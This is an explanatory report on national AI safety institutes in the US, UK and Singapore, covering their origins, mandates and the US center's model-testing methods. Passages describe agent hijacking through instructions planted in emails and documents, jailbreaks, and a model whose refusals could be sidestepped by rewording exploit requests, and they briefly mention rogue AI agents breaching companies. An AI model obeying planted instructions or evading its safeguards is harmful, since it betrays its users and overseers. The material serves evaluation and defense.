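# Building a National AI Safety Institute: Lessons from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore

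## What an AI safety institute does, and how the US, UK and Singapore institutes began

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence, usually without power to regulate it. The United States and the United Kingdom announced the first two a day apart in November 2023. Japan set one up in February 2024, and Singapore followed in May by giving the role to an existing university research center. Roughly ten governments now have such a body or have decided to build one.

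The institutes mostly test models. A model is the trained program inside an AI product, such as the language model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of data instead of writing its abilities in by hand, so even they have to test it to learn what it can do. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are the main reason the institutes exist.

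### Why governments wanted their own experts

Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding policy paper. Her department was poorly equipped to respond. It employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, but in June 2023 only one was a frontier AI researcher, a doctoral student who had paused his PhD to join, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The Taskforce became the institute two months after that report.

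A government without such people has to rely on what a developer says its model can do. The Taskforce described this as companies "marking their own homework". According to the policy paper, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, without a common quality standard, and outsiders could not verify the results.

Taken alone, this is an argument for outside testing, but not necessarily by the state. The nonprofit ARC Evals had already tested systems for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, and the Taskforce signed it up as a partner. The case for doing the work inside government rests on two further claims in the policy paper. The first is that judging whether a model gives real help with a weapon can require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The second is that ministers can't make good rules for a technology they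 barely understand. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is a reason to employ experts somewhere in government, not necessarily in an institute of their own.

### Testing a model, setting a standard, enforcing a rule

The UK institute has never had the job of approving models for release, although people sometimes talk as if AI safety institutes do this. Its founding paper defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties, and says they are not a pass/fail test and set no conditions for deployment. The institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions.

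A standard is a different kind of thing: a published specification or method that many parties agree to use. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a US government explainer on world trade rules, gives the usual legal distinction. Governments impose technical regulations, and compliance is mandatory; compliance with a standard is voluntary. A standard can still acquire force later. According to NIST's *Learn More About Standards*, an international standard generally has no legal status unless a regulatory authority requires conformance to it. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the agency that hosts the US center.)

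To evaluate whether a model can break into a company's network, an institute builds a practice network, gives the model some tools and records how far it gets. A standards body might then publish an agreed way to run the test, including how many attempts the model gets and how to report the score. Developers may follow or ignore this standard. A parliament would be regulating if it required every developer to run the test and barred the release of models above a certain score, and somebody would need the power to punish developers who refused.

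Part of the confusion arises because testing happens at every stage. Trade lawyers call checking a product against a regulation or a standard "conformity assessment", and laboratory testing is one way to do it. A laboratory tests a kettle against a specification, but evaluators of frontier models in 2023 mostly had no specification to use, so they could describe a model but not certify it.

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) wrote in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that evaluations are useful because passing or failing them should lead to predefined actions. The UK government had said that its own evaluations did not work this way. Both positions can hold only if someone other than the institute defines the actions, whether a developer in its own safety policy or a regulator acting under a law. If nobody has defined them, no one is required to act on an alarming test result.

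### What the staff do all day

Araujo and colleagues sorted the work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations running through all of it.

The UK government's first list of things to evaluate shows how broad the research could be. Evaluators would measure whether a model helps people do harm, for instance in cybercrime or in acquiring weapons. They would study effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and loss of privacy, partly after release, using usage data and incident reports. They would attack a system's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. They would also look for abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The UK institute has also done research beyond testing, including work on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system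 is safe in a particular setting.

Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, which means working out good practice and writing it down, from setting one, which means turning that guidance into an official and often enforceable rule. The US center was developing standards when it drafted guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024. The UK left standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Japan's institute planned to examine and adopt other people's evaluation methods and announced that it would do no research and development of its own. The European Union's AI Office goes furthest, since it evaluates models, steers the writing of codes of practice and enforces the AI Act.

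Cooperation means getting findings to people who can use them. The UK institute housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and institutes share results with each other and with developers. They also advise their own governments, sometimes including the head of government. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. Zhang (2026) reported in *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that Burnham had recently spoken with the UK institute and the heads of several AI laboratories, and had come to believe that AI research may be nearing a phase with little or no human involvement. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (2026), had sent him a letter dated the day before the announcement, which his office published.

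### How the three began

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce and wanted it to have the same agility and delegated authority, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth, a technology investor, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 2 November, as the first global AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute took over only the safety research and evaluations. The department kept the Taskforce's other jobs of finding uses for AI in public services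 and strengthening British AI capabilities.

By February 2024, the AI Safety Institute had begun pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of models before their developers release them to the public. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that by that spring its technical team had grown from one researcher in June 2023 to more than 30.

The American announcement came on 1 November 2023, also at the summit and in the same week as an executive order on AI from President Biden. The founding press release from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) gave the new body the lead on evaluating the most advanced models, but the specific tasks began with standards. It was to help develop them for the safety, security and testing of models, write others for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. The next day NIST (2023) called for companies and other outsiders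 to join a consortium on evaluation methods, which it described as a core element of the institute. (The body has since changed its name twice, in June 2025 and in autumn 2026.)

NIST is an unusual place for work on catastrophic risk. It is part of the Commerce Department and one of the oldest physical science laboratories in the United States. Congress founded it in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany and held industry back (NIST, 2009). Its staff work on things like atomic clocks, computer chips and the electric grid. Its mission is to promote innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science and standards. It does not regulate industries or enforce standards, according to *NIST*, a profile by the engineering association IEEE.

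The US center inherited NIST's long practice of working with companies voluntarily, along with some existing AI work. NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks earlier in 2023, and Japan later aligned its own guidelines for business with it. NIST had no power, however, to compel a company to hand over a model.

Singapore used an existing center for its institute. It had launched the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022, with S$50 million of public money, to work on "trust technologies". The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency for the digital economy, explained in *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) that these were tools for analyzing data without exposing it and for verifying how AI systems perform. The center was also to train 100 specialists and help companies turn research into products. When the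 British launched their institute, IMDA agreed to work with it on evaluating frontier models. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, endorsed the principle that governments should be able to test such systems in a statement that accompanied the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

Six months later, on 22 May 2024, IMDA designated the center as the national institute, as announced in NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA develops baseline policy and represents the institute abroad, while the center leads the technical work with IMDA. The two organizations test how models behave in languages other than English and how AI agents, systems that act on their own, handle sensitive data. Sector regulators, such as those for banking or medical devices,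 still set binding rules.

### An early typology and its critics

Araujo and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2024 and found seven jurisdictions with something like an institute. They put three of them, the UK, the US and Japan, in a "first wave". First-wave institutes were small, technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI rather than on every AI question a government had, and they had no regulatory powers. According to the survey, it was not yet clear whether Singapore's relabelled center worked like the others.

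The typology is still in use, but it was based on little evidence, largely from one working institute and the plans for two others. Of the three first-wave institutes, only the UK's had published substantial work on evaluations. The US center had detailed plans, and Japan's institute had a description of its role.

Araujo and colleagues also recorded the complaint that the institutes were too specialized. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers can game benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring models) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), that these methods cover bias and fairness poorly, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a school. There is some evidence for this. Bias was on the UK government's list in 2023, yet the evaluations that the UK institute reported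 in May 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and ways around safeguards. Other critics, especially American interest groups, complained instead that any focus on safety harms a country's innovation and competitiveness.

AI safety institutes also risk duplicating the work of others. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization already write standards, and the United Nations already convenes governments, including China and the poorer countries that the early institutes left out. The institutes may duplicate each other's work too, because each tends to run general tests that aren't specific to its own country. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes specialize or that small countries share a regional one, though they noted that some redundancy is useful as a second line of defense. But the tenth institute to run the same test on the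 same model adds very little, so a country founding one now needs some idea of what it will do that the UK institute doesn't.

The most awkward criticism is that the institutes are too close to industry. An institute without legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In 2024 Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Journalists reported that other companies had held back, which the institute denied. Critics feared that officials who depend on companies' goodwill would be lenient with them, and that voluntary testing would weaken support for legislation. Araujo and colleagues answered that institutes should be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies, though they conceded that a single agency with both experts and legal powers might write better rules. They also observed that companies cooperate partly because they expect tougher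 enforcement if they don't. If that's right, voluntary access works best where legislation is a credible threat, and an institute in a country that has ruled it out has less leverage.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, keeps the 2024 grouping and adds that institutes are also limited by their national jurisdictions, so they can do little about enforcement gaps that cross borders.

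### Later institutes, and what to ask of each

South Korea and Canada founded institutes in November 2024. France and India announced theirs in January 2025, and Australia followed with an announcement in November 2025. On 8 June 2026, Germany formally decided to establish one (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Many of these institutes belong to an international network that runs joint tests.

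The shared label hides a good deal, and six questions bring most of it out:

- Who hosts the body? A ministry, a measurement agency and a university hire under different rules and answer to different people.
- What may it do? Most can only test and advise, but the EU's AI Office can also enforce.
- What does it test: frontier models before release, or finished applications in local languages? These need different staff and very different amounts of computing power.
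- How does it get access, and can a developer withdraw it?
- What does it cost, and for how many years has anyone promised the money?
- What does it publish? Findings that stay between an institute and a developer may improve a model, but outsiders can't check them, and checking was the original complaint about companies testing themselves.

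## How the US center tests a model

NIST cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so the US center gets early access through voluntary agreements. It made the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center was by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name it kept until autumn 2026. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said both were still in effect under updated memoranda.

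### Testing with the safeguards off

The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers. The center had completed more than 40 such evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers frequently give the center a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to write an attack on a piece of software scores zero on a hacking test, even if it could have written the attack. Anyone who later finds a way around the refusals can use that hidden ability.

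The center usually tests a model with some of its safeguards on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a Chinese model, distinguishes system-level safeguards, such as filters that watch a conversation and block parts of it, from model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into the model. For its capability tests, the center used versions of three American models (Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) without the system-level safeguards. It left the trained refusals in place in every model. The scores are therefore closer to a model's full ability than scores from the public version would be, but they can still fall short of it.

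Some of the experts needed for these tests work elsewhere in government. The center convenes experts from several agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce, and the agreements allow work in classified environments. The British founding paper had argued that judging whether a model helps with weapons can require secret knowledge. Through TRAINS, the center, which is part of a measurement agency, can draw on people with that knowledge without hiring them all.

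In August 2026, the White House added a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, The Next Web).

Work under the agreements mainly serves developers and officials. Outsiders can learn more about the center's methods from its reports on Chinese open-weight models. The center can test these models without anyone's permission because their developers publish the trained parameters.

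### DeepSeek V4 Pro, step by step

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models in late April 2026. CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of the larger one, V4 Pro, on 1 May.

The center ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings that DeepSeek recommended. Before relying on its own results, it ran GPQA-Diamond, a science test for which DeepSeek had published a score, and got a matching result. This is a simple check that the evaluator hasn't broken the model by installing it badly.

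The center had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them by their results. There were nine, in five domains:

- **Cyber:** CTF-Archive-Diamond, 285 difficult "capture the flag" hacking puzzles.
- **Software engineering:** SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real problems in open-source code, and PortBench, which asks it to rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language.
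- **Natural sciences:** FrontierScience, with olympiad and doctoral-level problems, and GPQA-Diamond, with graduate-level multiple-choice questions.
- **Abstract reasoning:** the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation.
- **Mathematics:** three sets of problems from high-school competitions.

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are held-out benchmarks, meaning their tasks are private. When a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, which evaluators call contamination. A high score may then reflect memory more than skill. Keeping tasks private reduces this problem, but they become less secret as they are used. The ARC tasks are only "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them. The center also accesses closed models through cloud services, so it has to send its private tasks to computers it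 doesn't control.

When it tested models as agents, the center gave each one the same scaffold, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. It used a simple scaffold from Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. Each model also had the same limit on the tokens, or short pieces of text, it could read and write. Each token written counted as 1, each distinct token read counted as 0.23, and every token read, including repeats, added 0.02. The weighted total could not exceed one million on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, or 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified.

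The center compared V4 Pro with three American models: GPT-5.5, which ranked first overall; Opus 4.6, which V4 Pro roughly matched according to DeepSeek's own figures; and GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper model that the center also used to compare costs. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
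| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
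| All | Ability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro scores within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks. It trails by 33 to 39 points on the other three (the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2). It beats Opus 4.6 on four of the first six, but is 199 points behind it on the overall scale.

### Item response theory

The ability scores in the last row come from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If two students sit different exams, their percentages aren't comparable, because one exam may have been harder. The method corrects for this by estimating each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. The center treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

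It uses the simplest version, with one parameter per task. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The model's chance of success depends only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (δ). The chance is 50% when they are equal, rises towards 100% as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty, and falls towards zero as difficulty increasingly exceeds ability. Nobody observes θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. For the DeepSeek report, that table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The center gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain.

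The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on the gap in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels. The center reports abilities on a scale like that of chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten and 200 by about three.

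GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between roughly 420 and 500 points, and the 93% becomes a range of 92% to 95%.

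In the table, only the benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 100% shows odds that far apart. The ratio is about five on the hacking puzzles and 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified. These ratios are smaller partly because a benchmark mixes tasks that almost any model solves with tasks that almost none do, and averaging over them shrinks the ratio. But the formula also assumes that the same factor of 14 holds for every task, whether it concerns chemistry or hacking, and the table gives some reason to doubt that.

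The method's main advantage is that it still works when the tests change. In December 2025, CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave plain accuracy on eight benchmarks. Only four of those were still in the suite five months later. The center keeps results from retired benchmarks in its statistical fit, so it can place old and new models on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common.

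### Eight months behind, at what price

To convert the ability score into a lag, the center looked at when American models had reached the same level. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But in its technical paper, the company described V4 as "3 to 6 months behind" the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. The company and the center may therefore disagree by only a few months.

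The lag measures how long ago the leading models were as capable as V4 Pro is now. It does not forecast how long DeepSeek will take to match today's leading models.

For the cost comparison, the center wanted an American model of similar quality and price. It excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. The center then added up what each model's tokens cost on tasks that both had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more. (PortBench dropped out because it awards partial credit, which the cost method couldn't yet handle, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical trouble with the GPT-5.4 mini run.)

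List prices would have been a poor way to compare the models' costs, because the bill depends on how much a model reads, rereads and writes. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, less for output, and about a fifth as much for input that its servers had stored from earlier in the task. The center's method still understates the cost of a model that spends heavily on tasks it fails, because it excludes those tasks.

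### Hijacked agents and missing refusals

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The center's report placed the model's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and its hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, then about four months old. Besides capability, the center tested whether outsiders can take control of the model and whether it helps people do harm.

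In agent hijacking, an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email it has been asked to sort. The center tests for this with HijackEval, a private benchmark that puts a model in a simulated office, plants attacks in invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and records whether the model carries out the attacker's task. For each model, the center used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured that attack on another set. None of the 31 attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The center also ran an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. This second test is weak evidence for a ranking because it covered only one malicious task and one route of attack.

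The center also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests for hacking help that had an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. Public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, barely helped and often made the answers less detailed. But the model never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit step by step, with no mention of crime. Its safeguards apparently respond more to how a request is worded than to what it would produce. Testing only the 30 requests would have given a much better impression of the model.

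In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models the center tested, but far more than American ones. This benchmark measured whether a model complied and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were correct. The center notes that all these results are a lower bound on the risk of misuse, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

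### A joint test with the British

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The US center and the UK institute released a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 23 July. A country can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so even a few days' warning has some value.

The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable version and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The US center's report two weeks earlier had given GLM-5.2 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points between assessments means little. The most serious outcome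 is a model running code of its own choosing on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3 reached step 17 of 32, on average, in a simulated attack on a company network, run on one of the UK institute's cyber ranges. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the leading American models 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. They added that the range had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its builders had deliberately included. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

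Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of the tests. They computed its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone and published the result with a wider margin of error than other models had. This margin covers chance variation in the 41 tasks, but not the possibility that K3 is unusually weak at exploits and better at other cyber tasks.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

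The most detailed criticism of the DeepSeek report came from Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of the newsletter Interconnects. They pointed out that three benchmarks produce most of the gap and that each has a problem. The center ran V4 Pro on only a subset of the hacking puzzles and estimated its results on the rest with the same statistical model. PortBench is private. On ARC-AGI-2, the center scored answers differently from the public leaderboard.

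The center had disclosed the first and third of these points in its notes. Its advance commitment to the benchmarks rules out picking them to make DeepSeek look bad, but doesn't show that the suite is a fair sample of what models do. The three benchmarks also dominate partly because models already score near the maximum on the others. When every model scores at least 90% in mathematics, their scores can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

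Two of the three benchmarks with a large gap are the held-out ones, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained on public tests, deliberately or not. But the third, the hacking puzzles, is public, and V4 Pro does as badly on it. A simpler explanation is that V4 Pro is weaker at long or unfamiliar problems. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Other measures mostly give shorter lags, but they also put American models ahead. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own capabilities index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. The estimate for a single model depends heavily on the index. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models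 Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind on an index weighted towards agents and short coding problems, and four to five months behind on Epoch's. An eight-month lag for V4 Pro is defensible but at the high end, and the true figure is probably between four and nine months.

Brand and Lambert also objected to the simple scaffold. Developers train their models to work inside richer tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and a model may do much better there. They cited Bun, a real project whose code had moved from one programming language to another with a million changed lines, though benchmarks suggested this was impossible. The center says it holds scaffolds and budgets constant so that scores are comparable. That's reasonable for ranking models, although Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, warns that fixed budgets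 can reorder systems as well as understate them. It's worse for judging how dangerous a model could be, since attackers will use whatever tools work best. Small details of setup also matter. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics when the center left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

### Private tasks and public trust

Outsiders cannot check whether PortBench's tasks are sound. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmarks in general should publish results for each question. Researchers can use this data to find faulty questions and to see whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or something irrelevant, such as formatting or contamination.

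If the center published its tasks, they would no longer work as a held-out test, and publishing its biology questions could do harm. As a compromise, the center could release whether each model passed or failed each numbered task, without the task text. Others could then redo the statistical analysis, but they could not judge the questions. The center has promised a detailed description of PortBench.

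The administration has been less open about the wider American testing effort. In autumn 2026 it declined to give key documents on its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Public rules for the testing would make secret test questions easier to accept.

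### Does exam theory work on AI models?

Exam statisticians usually have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, while AI evaluators have few models and many questions. The models also come in families with similar abilities. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting the statistics across 18,000 simulated combinations of conditions, based on six well-known benchmarks. The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster ones could produce unreliable rankings and estimates of task difficulty when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

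The center's 35 models are a small sample by these standards, but it chose the one-parameter version for its simplicity and predictive success, and a statistical model with fewer parameters can go wrong in fewer ways. Richer versions also estimate how sharply each task or benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, as Epoch does for whole benchmarks. They fit real tests better but need more data. The center has published the formula and the weights but has not said which fitting tool it used, so it is unclear how far the findings of Jiang and colleagues apply.

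Item response theory can evidently work on AI data when there is enough of it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted the theory to a larger sample, the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 safety questions, and could predict the models' performance from 1 to 3% of the questions.

NIST has also worked on the underlying statistics. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of publication AI 800-3, distinguishes two meanings of a test score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind, and it is less certain because the test contains only a sample of them. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most leaderboards don't say which one they report, though most readers want generalized accuracy. NIST tried its methods on 22 models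 and three benchmarks, and showed how to estimate question difficulty and measure how consistently a model answers the same question.

### A neutral place for private data

On 27 July 2026 a different part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, announced a platform that takes another approach to secrecy. NIST (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) as a sealed testing environment with two kinds of participants. Data providers submit an original dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it, while model providers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data and scores them all in the same way. Data providers learn which model does the task best, and model providers learn how their models perform on unseen data.

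NIST owns neither the data nor the models, so it has less reason to favor anyone. A hospital could, in principle, find out which model reads its scans best without giving the scans to an AI company.

The platform is still small, having started with three tests and results from a single model. In the first tasks, models analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *FAQs* list the material as quantum dots, genomics data and video events. None of the tasks concerns dangerous capabilities. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to expand the platform in four phases, towards hundreds of tasks, full automation, and enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data. It also plans a public leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. The timing depends on capacity and on how many organizations take part.

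### What a new body can reuse without early access

A new institute can use much of this method without an agreement with a developer. It can download an open-weight model, check its installation against a published score, run public benchmarks with Inspect under a fixed budget, and fit the one-parameter formula. The definition of weighted tokens and the statistical advice in AI 800-3 are public. Epoch AI's *Methodology* documents a similar index, which draws on results for many models and benchmarks, so a small team doesn't have to test every older model itself.

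A new team can also test safeguards. It should test the version the public gets, with its filters on, which it can access through an ordinary paid account. It can also test for hijacking by collecting public attacks and building its own simulated office. It would have to write its own questions, since the center's are private.

In NIST's November 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, the center asked for comments until 22 February on draft advice about measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. A month earlier, Scale AI had published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of models in chemistry and the first from its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

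A new body can't test unreleased models or versions with filters removed, and it won't have the classified expertise behind TRAINS. For closed models, it will measure what the public version will do, which may be much less than the model can do. Hardware also limits which models it can test. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and the center ran V4 Pro on some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. A team without such chips can test smaller models, or rent the large ones through a cloud service and have less control over the setup.

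A new institute would probably be most useful if it built its own held-out benchmark in a language or field that the US center doesn't cover. PortBench is a good pattern because models write a new version of existing software and hidden tests grade the result, so nobody has to judge the answers by hand. To link the new benchmark to existing scales, the institute would need to run it on models that others have already measured. Costa's calculations suggest that with six or seven shared models, an evaluator can reliably detect only distortions of about 25% between two scales, and that detecting a distortion of 10% would take roughly 23 to 31 models.

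## The US center's budget, leadership and independence, 2023 to 2026

The US center owes much of its technical reputation to NIST. In a letter dated 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd called NIST's experts "a trusted resource" for leading AI companies (Senator Budd's office, 2026). OpenAI seems to agree. Earlier that month it had called on the government to strengthen the center, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A company's praise for the center that tests its models is weak evidence that the tests are good, but the center needs developers' trust because it depends on them for early access.

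NIST could not give the center a law of its own, stable funding or protection from a change of government. The center has had three names in three years and lost two directors in 2026. In June 2026, officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of models.

### A consortium and a framework

The consortium that NIST called for in November 2023 grew to more than 280 organizations. It lets a small team consult people it could not afford to hire, and it lets companies comment on test methods before they become standards.

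On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and opened it to new members, according to *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. The consortium now has six task groups, one of which is working on a "zero draft" about testing and evaluating AI, an early text that standards bodies can later take up. Its goals now include promoting American AI technology. NIST said the reorientation would help carry out President Trump's AI action plan, The National (2026) reported.

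NIST's best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is older than the center. NIST published it in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for any organization that builds or uses AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital that buys software to read scans would name the people responsible for it (govern) and work out whom a missed tumor or a false alarm would harm (map). It would then test how often the software makes each mistake (measure) and decide whether to fix it, limit its use or drop it (manage). On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor for public comment.

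No law establishes the center, whereas Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Commerce Department created the center by announcement in 2023, and a later secretary could rename and redirect it in the same way. In 2024, committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills that would have written the institute into law, but neither bill passed.

### Two new names

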